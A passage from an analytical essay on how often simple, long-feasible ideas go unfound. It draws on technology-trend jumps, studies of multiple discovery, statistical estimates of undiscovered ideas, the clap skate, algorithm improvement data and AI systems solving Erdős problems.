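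Rockets passed a similar threshold. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so by Grace's rough calculation it must reach at least about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The previous record was 288 knots. She points out that people could have predicted this jump by comparing the trends for rockets and aircraft. A new neural network design could produce a similar jump if it were worse than the transformer on small problems but improved faster with size.

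Other jumps came from spending. Grace puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, at about $23 billion in 2018 money. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good. It never filled its holds. The ship was only 11 to 13 years early if warship sizes, used because there was no record of all ships, followed an accelerating curve.

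Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, leaves many of the records for ships and buildings out of his account of new technology because he thinks they mostly came from somebody having the means and the desire to build something big with existing methods.

The Paris Gun, which the Germans used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, sent its shells about 25 miles high, while the previous known record was about one mile. The shells were small and inaccurate, and the barrel wore out quickly. Grace thinks such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone considered it worth building. If so, it resembles the wheeled suitcase more than the flying shuttle, because it was delayed by a lack of demand.

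The George Washington Bridge in New York comes nearer to a simple idea. Long suspension bridges then usually had trusses along the sides to stiffen the deck, and their spans were typically about 60 times as long as the deck was thick. The designer, Othmar Ammann, left out the trusses and reached a ratio of about 350, relying on a theory, not yet confirmed, that the weight of a long deck helps to steady it. Neural network researchers also try leaving out standard parts of an architecture, but they can test the change in an afternoon, which was impossible with a bridge.

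Testing ceramics for superconductivity is the best candidate for a simple idea that searchers missed. Superconductors lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. Physicists discovered them in 1911, and the highest known such temperature then rose slowly from 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). After 1957 they took the leading theory to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin. In 1983 two researchers, Bednorz and Müller, gave up on the usual alloys and began testing oxides, which are ceramics. In 1986 they found one that became superconducting near 30 kelvin, and the next year a similar ceramic passed 90. That made cooling much easier, because liquid nitrogen, at about 77 kelvin, was now cold enough.

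Chemists had probably been able to bake such oxides for decades, but the theory discouraged them from trying, much as Yao's conjecture probably discouraged people from looking for better hash tables. The material was also hard to find because there are a great many possible mixtures. The temperature rose about threefold, which would count as a moderate improvement if it were a compute saving.

By this count, one of the ten jumps came from a simple idea that had long been feasible, or two if we include the bridge. If we also require a tenfold gain, the superconductor no longer qualifies, and the count is probably zero. But zero out of ten is weak evidence, because the true share could still be as high as 26 per cent, by the same calculation as for Potter's 60 inventions.

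One trend in 38, or just under 3 per cent, had a jump from such an idea. The researchers looked for trends with jumps, which would make this figure too high, but their method ignores ideas that only end a standstill, which would make it too low.

None of the ten jumps came from the long-delayed inventions that Potter discusses. This may be because AI Impacts needed numerical records. Nobody kept a yearly record of how well doctors could hear a heartbeat, so the study could not have detected a jump from the stethoscope.

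### Poor first versions and important measures

A valuable idea can look bad when somebody first tries it. Korzekwa found that the first version of a new technology almost always had little practical use. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. Early penicillin equipment could not produce enough of the drug to save the first patient. Nuclear weapons were the clearest exception, because the scientists had to make something usable at once.

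Rapid improvement usually followed. The brightness of artificial light doubled about every 10 years from 1800 to 1945, but after the laser appeared in 1960 it doubled every six months for more than 15 years. A simple change to a neural network that makes performance slightly worse could therefore be the poor first version of something good.

Experts also misjudge such ideas while they are competing to find them. Theodore Maiman built the first laser using a design that few of his rivals expected to work. Their own designs had clearer practical uses but were much harder to get right. Korzekwa blames scepticism and misunderstanding for most of a 10-year delay in developing penicillin. He offers these patterns as impressions from the cases he studied, and thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong.

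Jumps were much more common in product features than in other measures. AI Impacts separated features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures of how well it does its main job, such as the cotton one person can clean in a day. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, of which two were large. The other 22 trends averaged 0.7 jumps each, of which 0.3 were large.

Only six trends measured how well a product did its job, and none of them had a large jump. The computation needed to train a network to a given standard belongs in this group, because researchers work directly on reducing it. A sample this small could show no large jumps even if the true rate were 39 per cent. Grace lists as an open question whether a measure is less likely to jump when people put more effort into improving it directly.

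## What repeated discovery says about ideas not yet found

The number of people who independently found each known invention is indirect evidence of how many ideas nobody has found. If five people independently found a typical important idea, we would have it even without four of them, so few such ideas should be missing. If only one person found a typical idea, there are probably many others that nobody has found.

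When two or more people find the same thing independently, sociologists call it a multiple discovery, or a multiple. The discoveries can be a week or a century apart. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each worked out calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection. The fast Fourier transform and reverse-mode differentiation are also multiples.

### Lists of multiples

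In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 multiples, discoveries made independently by more than one person, in "Are Inventions Inevitable?". By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had collected about 260. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton pointed out that historians, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had independently observed that multiples are common during the previous century and a half.

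Merton thought that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. The flying shuttle shows why attention matters, since weavers had the materials for centuries and apparently nobody was looking. Merton also admitted that historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. So nobody could say how many competent people have to work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time.

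The lists also can't show what share of inventions were multiples, because the compilers collected only multiples. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter started instead from the 190 or so inventions that he later used to study waits. For each one he looked for other people who had independently described a mechanism that could have worked, made a serious attempt to build it, or succeeded. He found at least one such rival for 105 inventions (55 per cent). For 72 (38 per cent), two or more people succeeded or came close. Stainless steel had seven discoverers in four countries, none of whom knew of the others. The rate of multiples was about the same for mechanical, chemical and electrical inventions, and it changed little between 1800 and 1970.

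Some of these classifications depend on judgement. Potter left out Thomas Hancock's process for hardening rubber because Hancock had started by examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. But he counted a 1926 patent for a transistor, although the inventor probably could not have built one with the materials of the time.

The legal scholar Mark Lemley goes further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, claiming that two or more teams invented almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time. Potter's count doesn't support "almost all", since he found no rival for 85 of the inventions he counted, though some rivals may have left no record. Lemley adds that the exceptions often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment. This makes sense, because competitors are less likely to have been looking for something that was found by accident.

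### Counting whole fields

Potter's inventions are all famous. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviewed studies that tried to cover ordinary discoveries as well. The rates of independent discovery in those studies are far lower.

In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Sixty-three per cent said that someone else had beaten them to publishing a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 per cent said that this had already happened to their current project. Clancy reasons that if the average project was half finished, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent.

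Hill and Stein studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The biologists deposit each finished structure in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential until they publish. The deposits therefore show when two teams were working on closely related proteins without seeing each other's results. This happened for 2.9 per cent of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

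Painter and colleagues looked for new technical words in articles on evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011. Of the 3,488 new words that appeared again in a later year, 197 (5.6 per cent) had appeared in more than one article in their first year. Sometimes the same author had written both articles, so Clancy thinks the share introduced independently is closer to 2 or 3 per cent.

Two other sources give much lower figures. Michaël Bikard searched PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cited together in the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs, which would suggest a rate of about 0.03 per cent. But his method detects a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and he can read the full text of three papers that cite both, so it must miss many.

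The lowest figure comes from American patents. Until 2013 the United States generally gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else had applied earlier. When two groups applied for the same invention, the patent office opened an interference case to decide who had invented it first. It decided 1,329 of these cases between 1998 and 2014, equal to 0.02 per cent of the about 6.3 million successful applications in the corresponding years.

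Clancy's count is generous because it treats every patent interference as a multiple. But it may miss inventors who heard that a rival had won and never applied for a patent. Bikard points out in an INSEAD Knowledge article that scientific journals sometimes print two similar papers side by side so that both teams get credit, whereas technology has no such arrangement. Rival inventors therefore probably leave fewer records than rival scientists.

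### From simultaneous finds to a yearly rate

These studies measure how often two people find the same thing at about the same time. To estimate how many ideas are missing, we need the yearly discovery rate.

Clancy gets from one to the other with a thought experiment. Suppose a scientist has an idea that takes a year to develop, and there is a 2 or 3 per cent chance that somebody else will publish it during that year. If she drops the idea and the risk stays the same, the chance that nobody publishes it in the next 20 years is

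0.98²⁰ = 67 per cent, or 0.97²⁰ = 54 per cent.

So a typical idea that its finder abandoned would probably still be missing 20 years later. If the project takes two years instead of one, the same 2 or 3 per cent is spread over a longer period, and the chance that the idea is still missing rises to between 74 and 82 per cent.

The length of that period matters even more for famous inventions. Let s be the share of ideas that a rival also finds, and w the number of years in which the rival could find the idea without hearing that somebody already had. If the yearly rate is constant, the chance that an abandoned idea stays unfound for T years is

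(1 − s)^(T/w).

Clancy's first calculation uses an s of 0.02 or 0.03 and a w of one year. For Potter's inventions, s is 0.38. With a w of one year, an abandoned invention would almost certainly reappear within 20 years. The chance that it would still be missing after 20 years is 15 per cent if w is five years, 39 per cent if w is ten, and 62 per cent if w is 20.

Some rival inventors worked decades apart. A Catalan physician, Francisco Salvá, proposed an electric telegraph in 1804. Samuel Morse began work on his in 1832, apparently without knowing about Salvá's or two other early versions. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831. A high share of inventions can therefore have more than one independent inventor even if the chance of someone inventing each one in a given year is fairly low, so Potter's count doesn't show that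 a missing invention would have turned up quickly.

Clancy also estimated how often inventions are reinvented, using patents that later applications appeared to duplicate. In a sample of 1.4 million American patents issued between 1999 and 2007, about 14 per cent gave the patent office grounds to reject part of an application filed between 2008 and 2017 as not new. Many of the later applicants presumably narrowed their claims and got a patent anyway. Using other data on how often applications fail, Clancy puts the share of patents that somebody fully reinvented at no more than about 8 per cent in a decade. At that rate, 85 per cent of inventions would still be missing after 20 years if their inventors had given up.

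He puts little weight on this number because some later applicants may have been copying, and other people may have given up after finding the patent.

### How publication stops rediscovery

According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton argued that discoveries made by only one person need explaining, rather than those made independently by several. Merton thought others would have made the same discovery if they hadn't stopped looking when the first person published, since people rarely spend years searching for something already in print. He took scientists' anxiety about being first as evidence that they expected someone else to make the same discovery soon.

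If he was right, the rate of multiples reflects how fast news travels more than how many people could have made a discovery. Clancy describes some evidence that news matters. Around 2000 the American patent office began to publish most applications 18 months after filing, instead of waiting until it granted the patent. The number of later applications that clashed with pending ones fell by 5 to 15 per cent. The drop was modest, so secrecy at the patent office did not cause most of the clashes.

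A better test would separate two groups of researchers for years and see whether they made the same discoveries. The First World War came close to doing this. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared paper titles from the two sides and found that they grew less alike each year until the war ended. This suggests that the two sides were not simply finding the same things in parallel. But titles show topics rather than discoveries, and the war probably changed what each side wanted to study.

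American and Soviet mathematicians were partly separated for much longer. When contact became easier around 1990, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had been stuck on for 20 years. He had already asked everyone in America who might have known the answer. It turned out that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

Clancy notes that this influx of new ideas did not clearly transform American mathematics, since the number of papers and their citations changed little. Perhaps the most important results had already reached American mathematicians, or perhaps both sides had found them independently. He suggests checking how many of the 100 most cited Soviet papers that had not circulated abroad had an American equivalent. This would measure rediscovery directly, without the distortion from publication.

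### Apples and blindfolds

Even without publication, a large number of multiples does not mean that few ideas are missing. The historian of science Derek Price suggested treating discovery as a matter of chance. Suppose 1,000 blindfolded people each reach into a tree with 1,000 apples and grab one at random, and several hands can close on the same apple. The chance that one person misses a particular apple is 999/1,000, so the chance that all of them miss it is

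0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.368.

About 368 of the 1,000 apples are still on the tree. Another 368 have one hand on them, 184 have two, and 80 have three or more. So 42 per cent of the grabbed apples are multiples, yet more than a third of all the apples remain.

The general rule is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when it has many small, independent chances of happening. If each idea gets m finds on average, the share of ideas that get exactly k finds is

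m^k × e^(−m) / k!

where k! is 1 × 2 × … × k. For ideas with no finds, this is e^(−m).

If 38 per cent of the inventions on Potter's list had more than one successful inventor, the average m would have to be about 0.89, and 41 per cent of equally important ideas would never have been found. With his broader figure of 55 per cent, m would be about 1.44, and 24 per cent would never have been found. Alongside his 190 inventions, there would then be between about 60 and 130 equally important ideas that no one found.

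The lists of multiples need a different calculation, because they contain no single finds. In the Poisson distribution, the number of triples divided by the number of pairs is m/3. Suppose a list has 200 pairs and 60 triples. Then m is 3 × 60/200 = 0.9, and the missing share is again 41 per cent. (These counts are made up to show the method.)

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his papers, that the Poisson distribution predicted almost all the variation in the lists by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. He concluded in 1978 that a large proportion of possible discoveries fail completely, and that luck explains the record better than genius or inevitability. He also suspected that the lists leave out many multiples, especially those with only two or three discoverers. If the list in the example had omitted half the pairs and none of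 the triples, the true number of pairs would be 400, m would be 0.45, and the missing share would be 64 per cent.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, disagree with Simonton about how well a Poisson distribution fits the data. They examined Merton's list, a larger list of 1,434 multiples that Simonton compiled, 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank and a set of their own. In all four, discoveries with many finders were more common than the distribution predicts. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because such discoveries are rare, and a curve can fit most of the data well and still underestimate how often they occur.

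For their own set, Li and colleagues used citations to find influential papers that had replaced the same earlier paper. For example, Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 each reformulated Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of proof. This method is indirect, since two papers can replace the same older one with different ideas. It can also miss real multiples. The index they used gives a paper a high score when later authors cite that paper without citing its references. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) explains that if one co-discoverer cites the other, later authors tend to cite both, which lowers the citing paper's score.

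Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. Their data can't establish this, because it includes only breakthroughs that somebody made. They fit the long tail with a power law, in which the share of discoveries with k finders is proportional to 1/k^a for some fixed number a. This formula can't estimate how many ideas nobody has found, because setting k = 0 means dividing by zero.

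### Estimating what nobody has seen

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count the species in a forest and want to know how many they have missed. They often use an estimate devised by the statistician Anne Chao, which needs only two numbers. If f₁ is the number of species they saw exactly once and f₂ the number they saw exactly twice, the estimated number of unseen species is

f₁² / (2 × f₂).

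For inventions, f₁ would be the number with one finder and f₂ the number with two. If a list of 100 inventions has 60 with one finder, 30 with two and 10 with more, the estimate is 60² / (2 × 30) = 60 missing inventions. If instead 20 had one finder, 40 had two and 40 had more, it would be 20² / (2 × 40) = 5. The reasoning is that searchers whose finds are mostly new must still have much left to find, while searchers whose finds are mostly repeats have already found nearly everything.

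If discoveries follow a Poisson distribution and all ideas are equally easy to find, Chao's formula gives the expected number of missing ideas. If some ideas are harder to find than others, the true number is higher, so the formula gives a minimum. Potter found 118 inventions with only one success or near-success and 72 with several. If all 72 had exactly two, the formula would give 118² / (2 × 72), or about 97 missing inventions. If any had three or more, the estimate would be higher, because the formula divides by the number with exactly two.

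This estimate assumes that people keep searching after somebody has succeeded. In the example with 60 missing inventions, suppose 30 of the 60 single inventions would have had a second finder if the first had not published. Without publication there would have been 30 singles and 60 pairs, and the estimate would have been 30² / (2 × 60), or about 8. Slower news would have reduced the estimate from 60 to 8, even though the inventions and the searchers were the same.

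If the 1,000 pickers take off their blindfolds and take turns, they can see which apples have gone, so they pick all 1,000 with no multiples. If they are blindfolded again and the tree has 10,000 apples, they pick about 950, of which only about 5 per cent are multiples, and leave about 9,050. A low rate of multiples could therefore mean that no ideas remain to be found or that nearly all of them do.

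Ione's encyclopedia article *Multiple Discovery* (1999) notes that the concept of multiple discovery is meant to show how exchange within a community fosters discovery. But the more people exchange ideas, the less independent their discoveries are.

Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, measured parallel invention among engineers who design mobile phone standards. They matched attendance lists from 77 meetings between 1999 and 2010 to the patents that participants later filed. Inventors from different companies were up to about five times as likely to produce similar inventions if they had attended the same meeting, though the chance for a pair of patents was still at most 2.3 per cent.

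If two engineers file similar patents because they talked over lunch, we should count one find, not two. Counting two makes the search look more thorough than it was. In the Chao example, if 10 of the 30 pairs were single finds, there would be 70 singles and 20 pairs, and the estimate would rise from 60 to about 123.

### Hard ideas and easy ones

Both the Poisson calculation and Clancy's first estimate treat all ideas as equally easy to find. Suppose instead that 200 ideas became feasible 20 years ago. Half have a 20 per cent chance of being found each year, perhaps because many people want them, and the other half have a 1 per cent chance. By now people would have found about 99 of the easy ideas but only about 18 of the hard ones.

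A historian who studied those 117 discoveries would calculate an average discovery rate of about 17 per cent a year and expect about 5 of the 200 ideas to be missing. In fact 83 are missing, and 82 of those are hard ones. A rate measured on ideas people have found is therefore too high for the ideas they haven't found.

Multiples are a poor guide to hard ideas for the same reason. Suppose the example with 200 pairs and 60 triples also included 1,000 hard ideas, each found only 0.01 times on average. They would add about ten single finds and almost certainly no pairs or triples, so even a carefully compiled list of multiples would look the same. But the number of missing ideas would rise from about 490 to about 1,480.

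How easy an idea is to find depends partly on how important it looks. Clancy collects evidence for this. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein's structure would attract, using only what scientists knew before they began work on it, and found that many more teams worked on the more promising proteins. The most popular group of proteins had nearly 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that two teams had solved independently received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. In Hagstrom's survey, frequently cited scientists were more likely to report that somebody had beaten them to a result.

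Clancy thinks it is plausible that an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of being found each year. The chance that it stays unfound for 20 years is then 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, compared with more than half for an ordinary idea. He concludes that the "main trunk" of scientific and technical knowledge would survive the loss of any particular discoverer, but that the smaller branches would not.

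The exceptions are ideas that turn out to be important but did not look important beforehand. Few people work on them, so if one person gives up, it may be a very long time before someone else succeeds.

Potter replies that this may not be much of a risk. Multiples were common on his list, which includes some inventions whose importance was obvious from the start, such as the miners' safety lamp, and others that people came to value only later, such as electrical induction. He admits that this is weak evidence until somebody counts the multiples in each group separately. Even then, the list would leave out any unpromising ideas that nobody found.

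A large improvement in neural network architecture could belong to either group. Everyone in the field wants to train networks with a tenth of the computation, so the goal is as visible as the most popular proteins. But biologists know that the protein they choose has a structure to find, whereas architecture researchers have no list of possible changes that includes the right one, which may look useless in a small test. Physicists had the same problem before 1986, when they all wanted superconductors that worked at higher temperatures but hardly any of them were testing ceramics. If architecture research is like that, Clancy's 10 per cent would be a suitable yearly rate for the goal, but the rate for the particular change that achieves it could be much lower.

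## How often crowded fields with a clear score miss something simple

Most of the inventors described so far had no common score to measure their work by. A weaver in 1600 could not look up how his loom compared with the best in the country, and nobody rewarded him for finding out. Neural network researchers, by contrast, measure their results against everybody else's, so the nearest comparisons are fields where many people compete on a clear score, such as elite sport and algorithms research. Mathematics also belongs here, since a problem is either solved or open.

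### The hinged skate

A traditional speed skate has a blade fixed to the boot at the heel and toe. If the skater straightens the ankle at the end of a stroke, the tip of the blade digs into the ice. The clap skate has a hinge near the toe, so the heel can rise while the blade stays flat, and the skater can push for longer. A spring then snaps the blade back against the heel with a clap.

According to Futurism, Gerrit Jan van Ingen Schenau of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam began studying the ankle problem in 1981. In February 1985 a former sprinter, Ron Ket, skated 500 metres on hinged skates in 40.63 seconds, in a race the inventors' side arranged for the press. J. J. de Koning, who wrote a history of the skate, reports that the editor of a Dutch cycling magazine had had a similar idea. The European Patent Office then found as many as five earlier patents for a shoe that moves relative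 to the blade, the oldest from 1894.

Speed skating had a clear score throughout that time. The International Skating Union's *Speed Skating and the clap skate revolution* (2026) dates the union's first world championships to 1893. Even after Ket's race, professionals took 11 years to adopt the hinge. Beek, van Dieën and Smeets, movement scientists at the same university, describe a trial with a youth team in the 1994–95 season and three Dutch professionals who switched in 1996 despite widespread scepticism. Skaters broke nine of the ten world records in the 1997–98 season, and the union credits the new skate.

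Counting from 1894, the skate took 91 years to reach Ket's race and 102 to reach the first professionals, so it was late by any threshold up to 90 years. But a patent doesn't prove that a device would survive a race. If the early hinges were too heavy or too weak, the skate became feasible later and the wait was shorter.

The gain is hard to state in seconds, because skaters adopted other new equipment at about the same time. After the 1998 Olympics, Sportscience was still calling for studies to separate the effects. The gain was nowhere near tenfold, since a skater ten times as fast as Ket would finish 500 metres in about four seconds. Sport can therefore show that competitors miss simple improvements, but not how often they miss large ones.

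Dick Fosbury won the 1968 Olympic high jump with the Fosbury flop, in which the jumper goes over the bar backwards and lands on their back. By the usual account, the technique needed soft landing mats. If so, it is a weaker case than the skate, because the delay should be counted only from when the mats arrived.

Nobody has listed all the simple changes that athletes could have made to their equipment or technique, so we can't use these cases to calculate how often athletes missed one. Sport may also be less crowded than it looks. Thousands of skaters raced against the clock, but they were mostly trying to skate better on the skates they had, and few people were trying to improve the skate.

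### Families of algorithms

Algorithm research does have a list. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) collected algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and grouped them into 113 families. Each family contains the methods that solve the same problem, and the sorting family has 25. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, apparently an earlier draft of the study, covers only exact algorithms, which guarantee the correct answer.

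Around half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent, or about 16 families, had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. For problems of moderate size, between 30 and 43 per cent of the families gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware. That is a high bar, because hardware improved 30,000-fold over 30 years, or about 41 per cent a year, according to Lynch, a researcher quoted in Computing Community Consortium (2024).

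Lynch's example of a large improvement is the maximum subarray problem. Given a list of numbers, the task is to find the unbroken stretch with the largest sum. In the list 2, −5, 4, −1, 3, −2, the answer is 4 − 1 + 3 = 6. The obvious method adds up every stretch separately. For a million numbers, that takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ additions, or more than five years at a billion additions a second.

A better method goes through the list once. At each number it records the largest sum of any stretch ending there, which is either the number alone or the number plus the sum recorded just before it. For the example, these sums are 2, −3, 4, 3, 6 and 4, and the largest, 6, is the answer. With a million numbers, this takes about a millisecond. Lynch puts the improvement at a trillionfold, ignoring constant factors.

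The one-pass method brought a large gain and is simple, taking only a few lines of code. But a large gain found a year after the question arose isn't late. Sherry and Thompson's shares measure how much each family improved, but not how long the better method had been feasible or how simple it was. At most about half the families had a substantial improvement to miss, so the shares set only a loose upper limit on the rate of simple, late ideas. If an audit of the 16 most improved families found that three of the improvements were simple and more than 20 years late, those three would be less than 3 per cent of all 113 families.

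The families that never improved are also ambiguous, because the first algorithm may be the best possible or there may be a better one that nobody has found. Only a proof can distinguish these cases, like the one that settled how few probes a nearly full hash table can need.

The study is a useful correction to conclusions drawn from the famous algorithms discussed earlier. Its website, Algorithm Wiki's *Improvement Rankings*, shows that four of the families improved at rates that differ by orders of magnitude, and includes a warning that a few case studies are unlikely to represent the field.

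### Going through the Erdős problems

Open problems are written questions, so someone can attempt a whole list of them and count how many are solved. Since 2025 people have done this with AI systems, using them to search again where mathematicians have already looked. If an AI system quickly finds short answers, the mathematicians must have overlooked them.

The favourite list comes from Paul Erdős (1913–1996), who posed many hundreds of problems, mostly about numbers and networks. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website cataloguing them. By September 2026 it listed 1,217 problems, of which 652 were unsolved, according to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI.

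Some problems listed as open had already been solved. At the end of October 2025 the site marked 685 problems as open. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 helped them find published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. Solutions are scattered over many sources, and mathematicians have wasted effort on problems solved decades earlier.

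*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a review of AI in mathematics, describes a broader search in which an AI system screened 700 conjectures labelled open and human experts checked the results. The researchers classed 13 as dealt with, but eight of those solutions were already in print and only five seemed to be new. The system therefore found apparently new answers to 0.7 per cent of the problems and previously published answers to 1.1 per cent. The review cautions against reading 13 in 700 as a success rate, because the total mixes two kinds of result and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were really open.

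The same review gives counts from a public register of AI work on Erdős problems. In about 60 entries, an AI system worked with little human help and nobody found comparable earlier work. In about 25 more, somebody later found such work. If these two groups are typical, about three in ten apparently new solutions had a precursor that nobody mentioned at the time.

A search for precursors can never be complete. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the first case in which mathematicians recognised that an AI system working alone had solved a problem with no earlier solution in print. A forum member who had often tracked down old solutions looked for one and found none, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the result was new.

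In another sweep, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a program on the 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had translated into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the program resolved nine of them, or 2.5 per cent. The nine came from seven problems, and only four of those problems were indisputably settled, because some statements were parts or variants of the original question.

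These sweeps are weak evidence about crowded fields, because few people had tried many of the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the problems AI systems solved were obscure, and that mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular. The solutions were often straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Everybody had missed these simple answers for the same reason that weavers missed the flying shuttle.

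### Sixty-eight problems that people cared about

Epoch AI and Bloom built a list that excludes the forgotten problems. Bloom chose the 68 open problems he found most interesting and difficult, about a tenth of those unsolved in August 2026. A solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Most had attracted much attention over several decades. Bloom admits the choice is subjective, but he made it before any of the five models in the test attempted the list.

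Each model got one attempt at each problem, with at most $300 of computation and 72 hours, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved two of the 68, or 3 per cent. The other four models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, solved none. At that rate each solution costs about $10,000.

Epoch AI also let Astra try again with bigger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of over $220,000. It made 172 more attempts on 56 of the remaining problems without solving any of them.

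The five solutions differ a good deal in difficulty:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | How simple the argument is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproof | 2 of 4 | Linear algebra, with a clever construction |
| 74, on infinite networks | Disproof | 6 of 6 | Elementary |
| 126, on prime factors of sums | Proof | 4 of 4 | Elementary and reasonably short |
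| 548, on trees within networks | Proof | 1 of 3 | "Surprisingly short and elegant" |
| 571, on how many links a network can have | Proof | 1 of 3 | The hardest of the five, in Bloom's view |

Problem 548 is the clearest case of a simple idea that a crowded field missed. A graph is a set of points with links between some of them, and a tree is a connected graph without closed loops. The problem is a 1962 conjecture by Erdős and Vera Sós that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 links must contain every tree with k points. With n = 10 and k = 3, the threshold is five links. Five links can join the ten points into separate pairs, but a sixth must create a chain of three points, which is the only tree of that size.

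Mathematicians had proved many special cases, and Fan Chung called the full conjecture "one of the most tantalizing problems in extremal graph theory". Astra's proof takes every possible order of the n points, counts the points linked to the first one in each order, and adds up the counts. If the graph has m links, the total is 2m × (n − 1)!. If the graph also lacks some tree with k points, an argument that builds up the tree step by step shows that the total is at most (k − 2) × n!. Dividing both by (n − 1)! gives 2m ≤ (k − 2)n, so the graph has at most (k − 2)n/2 links, as the conjecture claims.

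This took 64 years, though it required neither a computer nor a new branch of mathematics. It is a better counterexample to the claim about crowded fields than hash tables are, because researchers there had a published conjecture to discourage them.

Problem 126 shows how large a missed gain can be. In 1934 Erdős and Paul Turán proved that if you add up every pair from n whole numbers, the sums together have at least about log n different prime factors. Erdős later asked for a proof that the number grows faster than log n. Astra showed that it is at least about √n. For a million numbers, this raises the guaranteed minimum from about 14 to about 1,000, if we ignore constant factors. Astra's four successful attempts contained three distinct proofs.

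Problem 74 may have stayed open for a different reason. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a certain kind of network existed, and Astra proved that it does not, so any attempt to construct one would have failed.

On a generous reading, three of the 68 problems (74, 126 and 548), or about 4 per cent, had a simple answer that people had missed. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 1 to 12 per cent.

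Three is also a minimum, since Astra can miss a short proof that exists. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contributed problems they had already solved with short, unpublished proofs, gives a rough idea of how often this happens. In its second round, four AI systems between them earned a passing grade on seven of ten problems. If Astra finds short proofs at the same rate, its three finds imply that about 3 / 0.7, or just over four, of the 68 have short proofs. The real number is probably higher, because First Proof accepted proofs in ordinary language and Epoch AI did not.

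That was the position at the beginning of September. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The share of problems a new searcher can solve evidently depends heavily on the searcher. To know how many of the other 12 solutions are simple, someone would have to read them and judge them by the same standard.

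A short paper can also rely on a long argument. Before the 68 problems, an OpenAI model had written an 18-page disproof of an Erdős conjecture about points at equal distances. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the paper could cite a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain. By contrast, an undergraduate could follow the count for problem 548.

### Announced successes without the failures

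Most reports of AI solving open problems omit how many problems the AI tried. As the mathematician Terence Tao said in a 2026 lecture, "Successes are announced and failures are not." *From Solvers to Research* and the Epoch AI list are useful because they include that number.

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of papers in which AI did substantial work, shows how large the distortion can be. Of the 717 records of named open problems it identifies, 521 (73 per cent) are apparently solved, 93 are partly resolved and 103 remain open. Mathematicians seldom write a paper about a problem that an AI system failed to solve, so we can learn almost nothing about the chance of success from the 73 per cent figure. The same kind of attempt succeeded 3 per cent of the time on the 68 problems.

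OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, is also a selection. None of the ten problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. One reaction, collected on the blog thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, was that two models already on sale could also prove one of the ten results, the existence of nonsofic groups, in an ordinary chat. Perhaps nobody had tried those models on the problem, or had tried hard enough. It is also easier to find a proof after hearing that one exists.

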